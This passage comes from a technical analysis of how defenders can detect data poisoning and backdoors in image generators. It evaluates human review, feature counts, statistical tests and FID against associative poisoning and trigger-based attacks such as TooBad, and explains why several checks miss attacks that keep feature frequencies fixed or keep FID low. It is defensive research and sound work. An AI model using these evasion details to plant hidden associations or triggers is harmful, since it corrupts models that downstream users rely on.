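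This sampling error is large, but so were some of the planted changes. If each feature appeared in half the pictures, the shift for cheekbones and sex on Diffusion-GAN would raise the expected number of matches from about 10 in a clean grid to 17 in a poisoned one. A person who knew the pair and counted matches would nearly always find more in the poisoned grid. For the same pair on DDPM-IP, the expected number would rise from 11 to 14, and the poisoned grid would have more matches only about three times in four.

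So "indistinguishable" is too strong for a reviewer who knows what to count, at least with the larger effects. It is probably about right for a reviewer who doesn't, because with 780 possible pairs, someone browsing a grid for odd combinations will find plenty by chance in a clean model's output.

#### When people do see an association

Kim, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, found that people could judge an association very well under favourable conditions. They showed 40 participants a reference set of CelebA faces and asked them to rank three other sets, with correlations of 1, 0 and -1, by the association between being a man and smiling. Each participant ranked five such triplets.

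| Correlation in the set | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in the reference set | 94.36% | 3.59% | 2.05% |
| 0 | 2.56% | 93.85% | 3.59% |
| -1 | 3.08% | 2.56% | 94.36% |

A participant who guessed would have put any given set in its correct place a third of the time. (The percentages fit 195 rankings, which is five each from 39 people, so one participant's answers seem to be missing.)

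The task was far easier than a defender's, so this result may not contradict the claim by Mohus and colleagues as directly as it seems to. The participants knew which pair of features mattered, and they could look at the reference set instead of having to remember or imagine what a normal set looks like.

The correlations were also the most extreme possible. At 1, every man smiles and no woman does, and at -1 the reverse is true. A viewer can tell these sets apart without estimating the strength of a relationship, because a single smiling woman rules out the first. Very few pictures would be needed. If men and smiles each make up half of an uncorrelated population, the chance that ten faces all fit the first pattern is 1 in 1,024.

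Another experiment in the same paper included smaller changes, though for only one feature. Participants compared a set in which half the faces smiled with sets in which the share ran from 0% to 100%, and marked whether the distribution of smiles was different. Their answers changed steeply when the share was below about 30% or above about 80%, and only gently in between. If a generator's share of smiles drifted from 50% to 70%, it would still be in the range where extra smiles made little difference to the answers, even though participants knew which feature to compare and could see the reference set.

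#### Moderate associations

Kim and colleagues did not test correlations between the extremes, where all the poisoned generators fall. Older work in psychology gives reason to doubt that people would notice these correlations by eye. In *Informal Covariation Assessment* (1982), Jennings, Amabile and Ross asked people to estimate how strongly two quantities were related in simple displays, such as lists of paired numbers. People barely noticed correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, and consistently reported a positive relationship only when the correlation reached about 0.6 or 0.7.

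The strongest association in the output of the poisoned generators had an average MCC of 0.48. People may be better at noticing combinations they care about socially, such as those in faces, than associations between paired numbers. But faces differ in dozens of other ways that compete for attention, so it would be optimistic to expect an unaided reviewer to do better with faces.

Jennings and colleagues also asked people to estimate relationships from general knowledge, without any data, and the estimates were often much too high. This suggests a second kind of mistake a defender could make. Reviewers may overlook an association they have no theory about, such as one between two ingredients in a recipe, and report one they expected to find whether or not it has changed. A planted association that agrees with a stereotype could be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer would already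 expect to see it.

### A procedure for reviewers

People see some things well and others hardly at all, so it makes sense to give them tasks they can do. The numbers below come from ordinary sampling arithmetic, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

Reviewers can look for altered pictures on sheets of about 20, checking for anything that recurs as well as for flaws. To have a 95% chance of including at least one altered picture, a sample needs about 300 pictures if 1% of the collection is altered, or about 30 if 10% is. Reviewers need to see several copies to notice repetition, so 300 is a sensible minimum even when the suspected share is higher.

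Those numbers are only enough to show a reviewer an altered picture. Suppose that reviewers reject 1.5% of altered pictures and 1% of clean ones, rates in the range that Jang and colleagues measured for pictures shown one at a time. If a quarter of the collection is altered, a reviewer who checks 800 pictures will reject about three altered pictures and six clean ones. Checking more pictures this way would not help much, because the two rates are too close.

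Before the review, the defender can add altered pictures to the set, ranging from one with a crudely pasted logo to one with a faint change, without telling the reviewers which they are. Reviewers who find all 20 of 20 altered pictures probably have a detection rate of at least 86% for that kind of alteration, at 95% confidence. If they find only the crude ones, the review is a check for crude alterations only. The defender must remove the added pictures before anyone trains on the set.

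**To check for associations, people should label the features and a program should count them.** Before anyone looks at the images, the defender should write down which pairs of features matter, such as diagnosis and sex for a medical generator. The features should be ones people can agree on. High cheekbones would be a bad choice because people label them inconsistently.

The defender can shuffle the suspect pictures together with pictures from a clean reference, so that reviewers don't know where each one came from. The reviewers check all the pictures for one feature, such as eyeglasses, and later go through them again for another, such as hats, so they never have to judge whether the two are associated. The defender then fills in a two-by-two table for each source and computes the two MCCs.

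With 400 pictures from each source, and both features reasonably common, the margin of error on the difference between the two MCCs is about 0.14. If people could label the features reliably, a shift of 0.22, like the one for cheekbones and sex on DDPM-IP, would exceed that margin almost nine times in ten. With 24 pictures from each source, the margin is almost 0.6. Labelling 800 pictures for two features takes 1,600 judgements, or about 80 minutes at three seconds each. Rare features need more pictures because most of the sample will be in a single cell of the table.

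A pass on the sheets means that reviewers saw nothing resembling the known alterations they can detect. Fainter triggers could still be present, and finding them may need specialized software. A pass on a pair of features makes a large shift in that pair unlikely. For instance, a difference of 0.03 with a margin of 0.14 makes a shift of 0.3 very unlikely, but a shift of 0.1 is still possible. Pairs that nobody wrote down remain untested. A failure also needs careful interpretation, because two clean generators trained with different random seeds can differ by more than the sampling margin.

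## Counting how often each feature appears

A classifier can label 10,000 pictures in less time than a reviewer needs for a few hundred, so a defender can use one to count every labelled feature in a large sample. The defender can then compare each feature's marginal frequency with the value expected from an untampered model.

### How to count

Zhang and colleagues used such counts to find out how far honest generators drift from their training data. A defender can follow the same steps:

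1. Train a classifier on labelled pictures of the kind that the generator makes.
2. Generate a large sample. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 images.
3. Run the classifier on the sample and on real pictures that the generator did not train on.
4. For each feature, take the difference between the two measured frequencies.

For a feature $C$, the shift is

$$\left|P^{\text{gen}}_{\text{cls}}(C)-P^{\text{ref}}_{\text{cls}}(C)\right|,$$

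where "cls" means that both frequencies come from the classifier's labels. The real pictures have to come from a clean reference.

Skipping half of step 3 and comparing the output with the frequencies in the dataset's own labels is a mistake, because it can make clean models look poisoned. The twenty frequencies of high cheekbones that Mohus and colleagues list for their models average 22%, while 45% of the training pictures have the label. Only two of the twenty are above 34%, so at least eight of the ten clean models fell more than 11 percentage points short of the labels. A defender using that comparison would have raised a false alarm on nearly all the clean models.

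The generators may not have caused most of that gap. A ROC value doesn't depend on the classifier's cut-off between yes and no, so a classifier with a ROC value of 0.923 and a strict cut-off could miss half of the high cheekbones and find them in about 23% of a perfectly faithful generator's images. The labels also contain errors. Wu and colleagues judged 57% of CelebA's positive goatee labels to be wrong, so counting the labels makes goatees look much more common than they are.

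With 10,000 images, the sampling margin is at most about 1 percentage point, but unpoisoned generators drift further than that on some features. In Zhang and colleagues' large diffusion model, trained on CelebA, the average shift was as low as 0.71 points for features that the classifier separates cleanly, such as eyeglasses, and 3.25 points for features that lie on a spectrum, such as youth. On DeepFashion, a clothing photograph dataset, the corresponding shifts were 0.98 and 4.73 points. If all the classifier's scores move by a small amount $\delta$, the measured frequency changes by roughly $\delta$ times the density of pictures at the cut-off, which is high for the spectrum features. A 5-point rise in eyeglasses is therefore much better evidence of tampering than a 5-point rise in young faces.

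It also helps to look at the scores themselves. If a whole distribution has slid slightly, the generator has probably just drifted. If a separate cluster of pictures has grown or shrunk, the mix of content has changed. (Kim and colleagues have a score for comparing these distributions, the single-attribute divergence.)

The suspect and the reference also need the same settings. Zhang and colleagues got larger shifts from the same diffusion model when they changed the procedure for removing noise. Changing the prompt can have a far larger effect. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label faces from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Women made up 22.6% of the faces for the prompt "A photo with the face of one person" and 54.8% when "one person" became "a person". A defender who worded the prompt differently for the suspect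 and the reference could easily mistake such a difference for poisoning.

### Tampering that shows up in a count

Counting works best when someone has removed a feature or added a conspicuous one. If a feature normally appears in 5% of pictures, a clean model should produce about 15 examples in 300, and the chance of it producing none is about one in five million. In one experiment by Jang and colleagues, a planted logo appeared in 10.5% of the output. A clean model would almost never produce that logo, so counting would reveal it if the defender had a detector that would notice it. Counting also reveals over-represented features if the excess is larger than the usual drift.

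Counting features in ordinary samples will miss a backdoor and any property that nobody labeled. Associative poisoning is also designed to evade these counts by keeping each feature's overall frequency the same. That is guaranteed only in the training data, so Mohus and colleagues also tested the model's output.

### The Mann–Whitney test and its results

They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which depends only on the order of the values. Ten clean models and ten poisoned ones give 100 pairs of one clean and one poisoned model. $U$ is the number of pairs in which the clean model has the higher frequency, and it should be near 50 if poisoning makes no difference. The twenty values can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and the p-value is the share of these divisions in which $U$ is at least as far from 50 as the observed $U$.

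For high cheekbones on Diffusion-GAN, the p-value of 0.315 corresponds to a $U$ of 64, meaning the clean model produced more faces with high cheekbones in 64 of the 100 pairs.

Because the test doesn't use the distances between values, one extreme model can't dominate the result. The drawback is that a small p-value can be hard to interpret. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* points out that the test also responds to differences in spread, even when the two groups have the same mean and median. If poisoning made a feature's frequency vary more from one model to the next, the test could give a small p-value even if the feature had not become more or less common on average.

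These are the two-sided p-values for the yes/no features at full strength, each from the attack that targeted the feature:

| Targeted feature | Diffusion-GAN | DDPM-IP |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 0.307 | 0.140 |
| Male | 0.910 | 0.850 |
| Mouth slightly open | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| Lipstick | 0.345 | 0.597 |
| Olive oil | 0.270 | not tested |
| Eggs | 0.438 | not tested |
| Vanilla extract | 0.712 | not tested |
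| Baking soda | 0.837 | not tested |

The 0.307 for high cheekbones and the 0.315 above come from the same comparison, but the first uses a bell-curve approximation and the second an exact count. The caption of the paper's table for these results names Recipe1M, but the features in its rows show that it covers CelebA.

None of the twelve p-values is below 0.05. In the experiment that varied the attacker's share of the data, the p-values for the mouth and lipstick pair were also all above 0.05. The smallest was 0.064, for lipstick at a 10% share. The poisoned models tended to show less lipstick at that share but more at 30%. An effect of the poisoning should grow with the attacker's share instead of reversing, so this looks like ordinary variation between models.

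Average colours on DDPM-IP did change. Models poisoned to strengthen the link between green and blue produced pictures with more green (p = 0.017) and more blue (p < 0.001) than the clean models did. Models poisoned to weaken the link between red and blue also produced more blue (p = 0.045). With six colour averages tested on this generator, an occasional p-value near 0.045 might occur by chance, but one below 0.001 would not be expected.

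Mohus and colleagues describe the increase in green and blue as slight, and argue that a defender without clean models for comparison would not notice such differences. They may well be right, but that is different from saying the averages stayed the same.

None of the twelve Mann–Whitney tests of colour averages on Diffusion-GAN was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.162. This kind of test cannot show that the averages are similar, although Mohus and colleagues call them "significantly similar".

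### What "no significant difference" is worth

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it.

The power of the cheekbones test follows from the spread of the twenty frequencies, whose standard deviation is 0.121. With ten models in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

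$$0.121\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{10}}\approx 0.054,$$

or 5.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 15 points. The requirement rises to about 16 once one allows for having estimated the standard deviation from so few models.

The average frequency of high cheekbones is only 22%, so a shift of that size would mean that poisoning had cut or raised it by nearly three quarters. Mohus and colleagues would have needed more than 90 models in each group to detect a 5-point shift with the same reliability. At four to eight days per model, that would take a single graphics card two to four years.

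High cheekbones may be an unusually bad case because they are a spectrum feature. When Zhang and colleagues trained their diffusion model with three different random seeds, each feature's frequency generally settled at about the same value each time. If the standard deviation between models were 1 point instead of 12, comparing ten models with ten others would be enough to detect a shift of about 1.3 points. The tests on the frequency of men could therefore be much more informative than those on cheekbones, but we can't tell from the p-values alone.

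#### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The defender assumes that the difference is large enough to matter and asks whether the data rule that out. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, two one-sided tests:

1. Before looking at the data, choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 percentage points.
2. Test whether the true difference is greater than -5 points.
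3. Test whether it is less than +5 points.
4. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if both tests are significant.

At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between -5 and +5.

The cheekbone frequencies would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. If the values in each group roughly follow bell curves of equal width, a $U$ of 64 suggests that high cheekbones were about 6 points more common in the clean models, with a 90% interval from roughly -3 to 15 points. The interval includes zero, so the groups do not differ significantly, but it also extends well beyond 5, so equivalence is not established either. Lakens calls such a result undetermined.

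His formula for the number of observations needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the chosen margin in standard deviations, and the two $z$ values depend on the significance level and the desired power. For a 5% level and 80% power, the numerator is about 17. A margin of 5 points is 0.41 standard deviations, so the test needs about 100 models in each group, even if the true difference is zero. With ten models in each group, the test could establish equivalence only to within about 16 points.

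It makes sense to base the margin on how the images will be used, for example on how far the frequency of a diagnosis could move before it harmed a medical model, even though the available models may be too few to show whether a change falls within that margin. When researchers have no practical reason to prefer a particular margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their resources allow them to detect. That would be poor advice for a defender with few models, because the margin could be too wide. With a margin of 16 points, a drop in high cheekbones from 22% to 7% would count as no meaningful change.

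### Classifier errors

Even an accurate classifier can give a poor estimate of how often a feature appears. Teo and colleagues had people label about 9,000 faces generated by the GAN StyleGAN2 and found that 64.2% were women. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% gave 61.0%. One with an accuracy of 86% gave 53.2%, which would make the generator look almost balanced.

The errors are partly predictable. If a feature's true frequency is $p$, the measured frequency is on average

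$$m=p\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Anyone who knows the classifier's error rates can solve this for $p$:

$$p=\frac{m-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

The more accurate classifier recognised 94.7% of the women and 98.3% of the men. With those rates, the formula corrects 61.0% to 63.8%, close to the true value. Teo and colleagues measured the rates on real pictures and found that they carried over well to generated ones.

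When the same classifier labels the suspect model's output and the reference, the constant part of its error cancels, but the measured shift is smaller than the true shift. It equals the true shift multiplied by sensitivity + specificity - 1. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues list for one of their CelebA classifiers.

| Feature | Accuracy | Share of a true shift that is visible |
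|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 99.6% | 97% |
| Male | 98.4% | 97% |
| High cheekbones | 86.6% | 73% |
| Pointy nose | 72.7% | 35% |
| Oval face | 70.9% | 27% |

If oval faces became 10 percentage points more common, the rise measured with this classifier would be less than 3 points. This problem is hard to see from accuracy alone because most faces don't have the oval-face label, so a classifier can be right about 70% of the time while missing many of the faces that have it.

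A general-purpose model can be less accurate than a classifier trained for the task. Zhang and colleagues also used Llama 3.2-Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, to label the faces without further training. Its accuracy averaged 77%, compared with 92% for their trained classifier. Newer models may do better, but a defender should check them on labelled pictures first.

In the poisoning experiments, the ROC values ranged from 0.805 for olive oil to 0.993 for male. Under the bell-curve assumption, a classifier with a value of 0.805 would show less than half of any true shift, so the non-significant result for olive oil is weak evidence that its frequency didn't change. For high cheekbones, the 16 points in the power calculation are a shift in measured frequency, and if about 70% of a true shift is visible, the true frequency would have to move by about 23 points to produce it.

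A classifier can also make a frequency appear to move when it has not. Suppose that it recognises 90% of high cheekbones in women but only 60% in men, and never sees them where there are none. In the worked example with cheekbones and sex, the poisoning moves most of the high cheekbones from women to men. The measured frequency before and after would be

$$0.32\times0.9+0.13\times0.6\approx0.37,$$

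$$0.03\times0.9+0.42\times0.6\approx0.28.$$

The true frequency is 0.45 both times, but the classifier's bias makes a change in association appear as a change in measured marginal frequency, which a defender could detect by counting.

Something like this may have happened in the experiments. High cheekbones were less common in the poisoned models on both generators, with the clean model ahead in 64 of 100 pairs on Diffusion-GAN and 70 of 100 on DDPM-IP. Together, the two results give a p-value of about 0.08, so chance is still a reasonable explanation. Mohus and colleagues could check by having people label some of the generated faces, or by measuring the classifier's errors separately for men and women.

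### A third feature could give the tampering away

The marginal frequencies of the two targeted features stay fixed in the poisoned data, but other features have no such protection. Take a third feature $Z$, such as lipstick in the attack on cheekbones and sex. Its frequency is the average of its frequencies in the four cells of the table, weighted by the size of each cell:

$$P(Z)=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,P(Z\mid ij).$$

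Suppose that the attacker picks both the pictures to remove and their replacements at random within each cell. Lipstick is then as common in each cell as before, and only the sizes of the cells change. Two of them grow by $\varepsilon$ and two shrink by $\varepsilon$, so the overall frequency changes by

$$\Delta P(Z)=\varepsilon\,\big[P(Z\mid 11)+P(Z\mid 00)-P(Z\mid 10)-P(Z\mid 01)\big].$$

The bracket is zero if high cheekbones go with the same increase in lipstick among men as among women. Otherwise the frequency of lipstick moves. Here is an example with the real cell sizes and invented frequencies for lipstick:

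| Cell | Share before | Share after | With lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, high cheekbones (11) | 0.13 | 0.42 | 1% |
| Not male, high cheekbones (10) | 0.32 | 0.03 | 85% |
| Male, no high cheekbones (01) | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1% |
| Neither (00) | 0.26 | 0.55 | 75% |

The bracket is 0.01 + 0.75 - 0.85 - 0.01 = -0.10. Multiplying it by an $\varepsilon$ of 0.29 gives a fall of 2.9 percentage points, from 47.1% to 44.2%.

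A defender with the training set and the correct frequencies would easily detect this fall of 2.9 percentage points. It is about twenty times the standard error, which is about 0.14 points in a random sample of 121,599 pictures. Counting all 38 untargeted CelebA features takes little extra work. A significance threshold of about 0.0013 for each of the 38 tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%.

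A 2.9-point difference in how often lipstick appears would be much harder to find in the output. If lipstick's frequency varied between models as much as that of high cheekbones did, the difference would be only a quarter of a standard deviation. A comparison of ten models with ten others would have an 80% chance of detecting it only if the standard deviation were about 2 points or less.

Mohus and colleagues report frequencies only for the features that each attack targeted, so we don't know whether any of this happened in the experiments. They already had classifiers for lipstick and open mouths, and could easily have counted both in the faces from the cheekbones attack. A shift in some third feature would give a defender a reason to look at the pairs, but finding no shift would not show that the dataset is clean, because the bracket can be zero for every labelled feature. They also describe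 a version of the attack that holds the frequencies of more than two features fixed, though they don't test it on generators.

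## Scoring fidelity with FID and similar measures

Feature counts cover only labelled features. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for how closely generated images resemble real ones, needs no labels. It compares two sets of images using about two thousand measurements from a neural network, including how each pair of measurements varies together, so it seems well suited to detecting a changed association between features. How well it works depends mostly on which images the defender compares the output with.

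### How FID works

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to compare GANs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect a set of reference images and a set of generated ones.
2. Run both through Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For each image, record the 2,048 numbers from which the network picks a class.
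3. For each set, compute the average of every number and the covariance of every pair.
4. Put these into the formula

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2\sqrt{\Sigma_g\Sigma_r}\right).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages for the reference and generated images, and the first term adds up their squared differences. $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices, with the variance of each number on the diagonal and the covariances of the pairs elsewhere. $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and the root is a matrix square root, which gives $\Sigma_g\Sigma_r$ when multiplied by itself. With only one number per image, the trace term would reduce to $(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, the squared difference between the two standard deviations. With many numbers, the term also depends on how they vary together, so an association can affect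 it.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, describe FID as a transport cost. FID replaces each set of images with a bell-shaped cloud of points that has the same feature averages and covariances. The score is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one cloud must travel to form the other. A lower score is better, and 0 means that the averages and covariances match. Two sets can still differ at an FID of 0, for example in how often three features occur together.

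Heusel and colleagues found that FID rose steadily as they degraded images with noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, and as they mixed ImageNet pictures into CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. The mixture is the closest of these tests to a tampered dataset, but most ImageNet pictures look nothing like a celebrity portrait. This makes it an easier case than associative poisoning, which replaces one portrait with another.

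### Why a good copy of poisoned data scores well

FID measures the distance between a generator's output and a reference set, usually the training set. If an attacker has poisoned that set, a generator that reproduces it perfectly gets an FID of 0, however large the alteration was. A clean generator would score worse against the same reference, so a defender choosing between the two by FID would, other things being equal, pick the poisoned one.

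Mohus and colleagues measured each of their generators against its own training set, because a real defender would normally have only the poisoned set. They consider a guaranteed clean dataset unrealistic. In *RA-ClipScore*, Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that FID, a related score called KID and their own method may not penalise the training set's biases when that set is the reference. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the extreme case with two sets of 30,000 real images. As they replaced images in one set with copies from the other, FID improved in an almost perfectly straight line, so a model that merely copies its training data would get the best score.

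A clean reference set removes this problem but leaves another. The square root of FID behaves like an ordinary distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Write $G$ for the generated images, $P$ for the poisoned training set and $C$ for the clean set. Then

$$\left|\sqrt{\text{FID}(G,P)}-\sqrt{\text{FID}(P,C)}\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\text{FID}(G,C)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\text{FID}(G,P)}+\sqrt{\text{FID}(P,C)}.$$

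Suppose the generator has an FID of 6 against its own training data, about what the Diffusion-GAN models in the average-colour experiments reached, and the poisoning moved the training data by an FID of 0.5. The generator's score against the clean set could then be anywhere from 3 to 10, so it could even score better against the clean set than against the poisoned data it learned from. The generator's ordinary errors are so much larger than the effect of the poisoning that they can hide or exaggerate it.

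A significance test against a clean set of photographs wouldn't show whether a generator had been poisoned. Every generator's images differ from real photographs in some way, so with enough images the test would reject every generator, whether or not anyone had tampered with its data. The defender needs to know how much the images from an untampered generator of the same kind would differ from the clean set.

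Mohus and colleagues could have answered part of this without training any new models. They already had the clean training set and the output of both groups of models, so they could have scored all the output against the clean set. That comparison would show whether FID can detect associative poisoning under good conditions, which scores against two different training sets can't show.

### How much a changed association adds

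An example with two features shows how large an effect to expect. In both the reference set and the generated set, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The features are uncorrelated in the reference set and have correlation $\rho$ in the generated set. The means match, so the first term of the formula is 0.

The cloud of points changes shape, though. It starts out round. With a positive correlation, it stretches along the diagonal on which both features rise together, where the standard deviation grows from 1 to $\sqrt{1+\rho}$. Along the other diagonal it narrows to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The trace term is the sum of the two squared differences in standard deviation:

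$$\left(\sqrt{1+\rho}-1\right)^2+\left(\sqrt{1-\rho}-1\right)^2=4-2\left(\sqrt{1+\rho}+\sqrt{1-\rho}\right)\approx\frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

The last column below gives the shift in one feature's average that would add the same amount.

| Correlation in the generated set | Added to the distance | Equivalent shift in one average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.07 standard deviations |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
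| 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.78 |

FID responds to associations, but only weakly to small ones, because halving a correlation cuts its contribution to about a quarter. The formula also squares shifts in an average, so small shifts add little to the score. A small change of either kind will be hard to find in a score that adds up differences across 2,048 features.

The formula uses only averages and covariances, so the calculation also works for yes/no features, with the MCC in place of $\rho$, once one puts both features on the same scale. When the association starts at $a$ and ends at $b$, the contribution is

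$$\left(\sqrt{1+b}-\sqrt{1+a}\right)^2+\left(\sqrt{1-b}-\sqrt{1-a}\right)^2.$$

For cheekbones and sex, this gives 0.17 on Diffusion-GAN, where the MCC went from -0.135 to 0.440, and 0.025 on DDPM-IP, where it went from -0.063 to 0.161. The MCC shifted about 2.6 times as much on Diffusion-GAN, but that shift would add about seven times as much to the distance.

These values can't be compared with a published FID of, say, 6, because the numbers that Inception computes don't have a standard deviation of 1 and none of them simply means "male". The real effect could be larger or smaller than the example suggests, and only measurement can show which. It could be larger if one of the 2,048 numbers responded specifically to the combination of male and high cheekbones. In the worked example from CelebA, the share of such pictures rises from 13% to 42%, which would move the average of that number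 by 0.86 standard deviations. The changed association would then show up in the first term of the formula, as a shifted average. A third feature, such as lipstick, could also change in frequency and increase the effect. The effect would be smaller if Inception's numbers barely depended on cheekbones.

### FID in the associative poisoning experiments

Mohus and colleagues conclude that their clean and poisoned models reach nearly identical FID scores, and that poisoning therefore doesn't harm the quality of the images. Their own Mann–Whitney tests give a more mixed picture. These are the results for the six yes/no cases:

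| Feature pair | Generator | p-value (two-sided) | FID of the poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones / male | Diffusion-GAN | below 0.001 | higher (worse) |
| Mouth slightly open / lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.038 | higher (worse) |
| Vanilla extract / baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | below 0.001 | lower (better) |
| Olive oil / eggs | Diffusion-GAN | 0.540 | no significant difference |
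| High cheekbones / male | DDPM-IP | 0.385 | no significant difference |
| Mouth slightly open / lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.970 | no significant difference |

The clean and poisoned models differ significantly in half of the cases, all of them on Diffusion-GAN. For cheekbones and sex, the p-value implies that the poisoned model had the higher FID in at least 97 of the 100 possible clean-poisoned pairs.

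The claim that the scores are "nearly identical" doesn't quite contradict the tests, because even a tiny gap can be significant if models with different seeds score almost alike. The phrase may fairly describe the size of the gap, but it doesn't show that poisoning left the fit to the training data unchanged. For two of the pairs, the fit evidently got a little worse.

For cheekbones and sex, the higher FID score means that the poisoned models matched the poisoned set less closely than the clean models matched the clean set. Because the reference changed along with the model, this result doesn't show that FID detected the planted association. The poisoned models may have reproduced only part of the association, or the poisoned set may have been harder to match for some other reason, such as the repeated pictures it probably contained.

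#### Why this gives a defender no threshold

In these experiments, poisoning raised FID for two pairs of features, lowered it for one, and made no clear difference for the other three. A defender therefore cannot rely on finding the normal range for clean models and flagging anything above it. Mohus and colleagues expect a high score to arouse more suspicion than a low one in practice, but a rule that flags only high scores would have missed the models with the planted link between vanilla and baking soda, whose FID was lower, and so better, than that of the clean models.

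The defender could flag unusual scores in both directions, but would then need to know the clean range very precisely. The experiment had a whole group of clean models for this, all with the same design and training recipe. Published scores are no substitute. Kim and colleagues and Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues both scored official versions of the same generators, using 50,000 generated faces and 50,000 real ones from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs:

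| Generator | FID in Kim and colleagues | FID in Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 3.17 | 2.94 |
| StyleGAN3 | 3.20 | 5.20 |
| Latent diffusion, 50 steps | 12.18 | 8.85 |
| Latent diffusion, 200 steps | 11.86 | 9.53 |

Nobody had tampered with these models, yet the two sets of scores differ by up to 3.3 points. They also differ on whether 50 or 200 steps gives the better score. Differences in image resolution or in the exact model files may explain these discrepancies. A defender who took one column as the normal value and measured the other would see a gap that looks like evidence of poisoning.

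The average-colour attacks add little evidence. On Diffusion-GAN, five of the six groups of poisoned models had lower FID scores than the clean models, with p-values of 0.030 or 0.061. The test gives exactly these values when it compares ten models with two, so FID seems to have been available for only two models in each of these groups. The smallest p-value the test can produce for groups of that size is 0.030. On DDPM-IP, none of the three attacks changed FID significantly.

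### Adding edited faces to a clean set

Kim and colleagues tested FID with a clean reference set, which gave it a better chance of detecting poisoning. They took two separate sets of 30,000 faces from FFHQ, one to represent the training data and the other to represent a generator's output. They then used an image-editing model to give faces makeup or bangs, and gradually added these faces to the second set. As controls, they added unedited faces and faces that the same model had processed with the neutral prompt "person".

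FID and the other standard scores stayed flat as the number of edited faces grew. Two scores based on named features rose in proportion to that number, and stayed flat for the controls. The edits made makeup and bangs more common overall and created combinations rare in FFHQ, such as men with makeup. A simple count of faces with makeup should therefore have revealed the change, which makes it easier to detect than associative poisoning.

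"Flat" here describes the plotted curves, which were not tested for significance, so FID may have risen by an amount too small to see. In the two-feature example, if the share of faces with makeup rises from 30% to 35%, the average of the yes/no makeup feature moves by 0.11 standard deviations, which adds only about 0.01 to the distance. The result can also be consistent with the rise that Heusel and colleagues saw when they mixed ImageNet pictures into CelebA, because pictures of unrelated objects change many of Inception's features at once, by a lot.

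An untampered generator can have a good FID and still get associations between features wrong. Kim and colleagues tested eight generators on FFHQ. One of them, ProjectedGAN, had an FID of 5.45, which is better than the 7.31 of the diffusion model iDDPM and less than half the score of latent diffusion. But it produced babies with beards and was the worst of the eight at reproducing how pairs of features occur together. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its design, which prioritizes matching the network's statistics over making faithful images. A defender therefore can't treat a strange association in the output as proof of tampering, or a good FID as evidence against it.

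### Models with triggers

Researchers who build backdoors into diffusion models usually report FID too, but they treat a low score as a sign of success because it shows that the model still makes normal pictures when nobody uses the trigger. This practice goes back to early attacks such as BadDiffusion in 2023.

In a recent example, *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) reports tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, in which the tampered models returned the attacker's target image for 98% of triggered inputs when 5% of the training data was poisoned. To measure FID, Truong and Le applied their attack and earlier ones to the same five pretrained models, with between 0.2% and 5% of the data poisoned, and scored only pictures generated without the trigger. Of the attacks they compared, TooBad had the lowest, and so best, FID and also reproduced the target image most accurately. These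 results rank the attacks but don't show how far any of them moved FID from its value in an untampered model.

FID and similar scores can't expose a trigger if the backdoored model and a clean one produce the same distribution of pictures from ordinary inputs. Any score computed from those pictures then has the same distribution for both models, whatever network or formula it uses. Generating more pictures doesn't help, because random noise will almost never contain the trigger by accident.

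Scoring triggered outputs would be a different matter. If every triggered input gives the same target image, the generated set has no variation, so $\Sigma_g$ is 0 and the formula becomes

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_r).$$

If the triggered outputs are all the same image, their score is at least the total variance of the reference set, which is far higher than a working generator's score. But a defender who can produce these outputs has already found the trigger and would see the repeated image without computing anything.

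FID can still help detect a poorly made backdoor. Truong and Le point out that a badly damaged model may produce unrealistic pictures, or occasionally return the target without the trigger. This damage could raise FID, but so could ordinary poor training. Targets that appear without the trigger are easier to find by looking at the pictures than by computing FID.

### Other things that move FID

A defender who has a clean reference will want to compare the suspect model's FID with another model's. Several differences unrelated to poisoning can change the score by more than a small amount of poisoning would.

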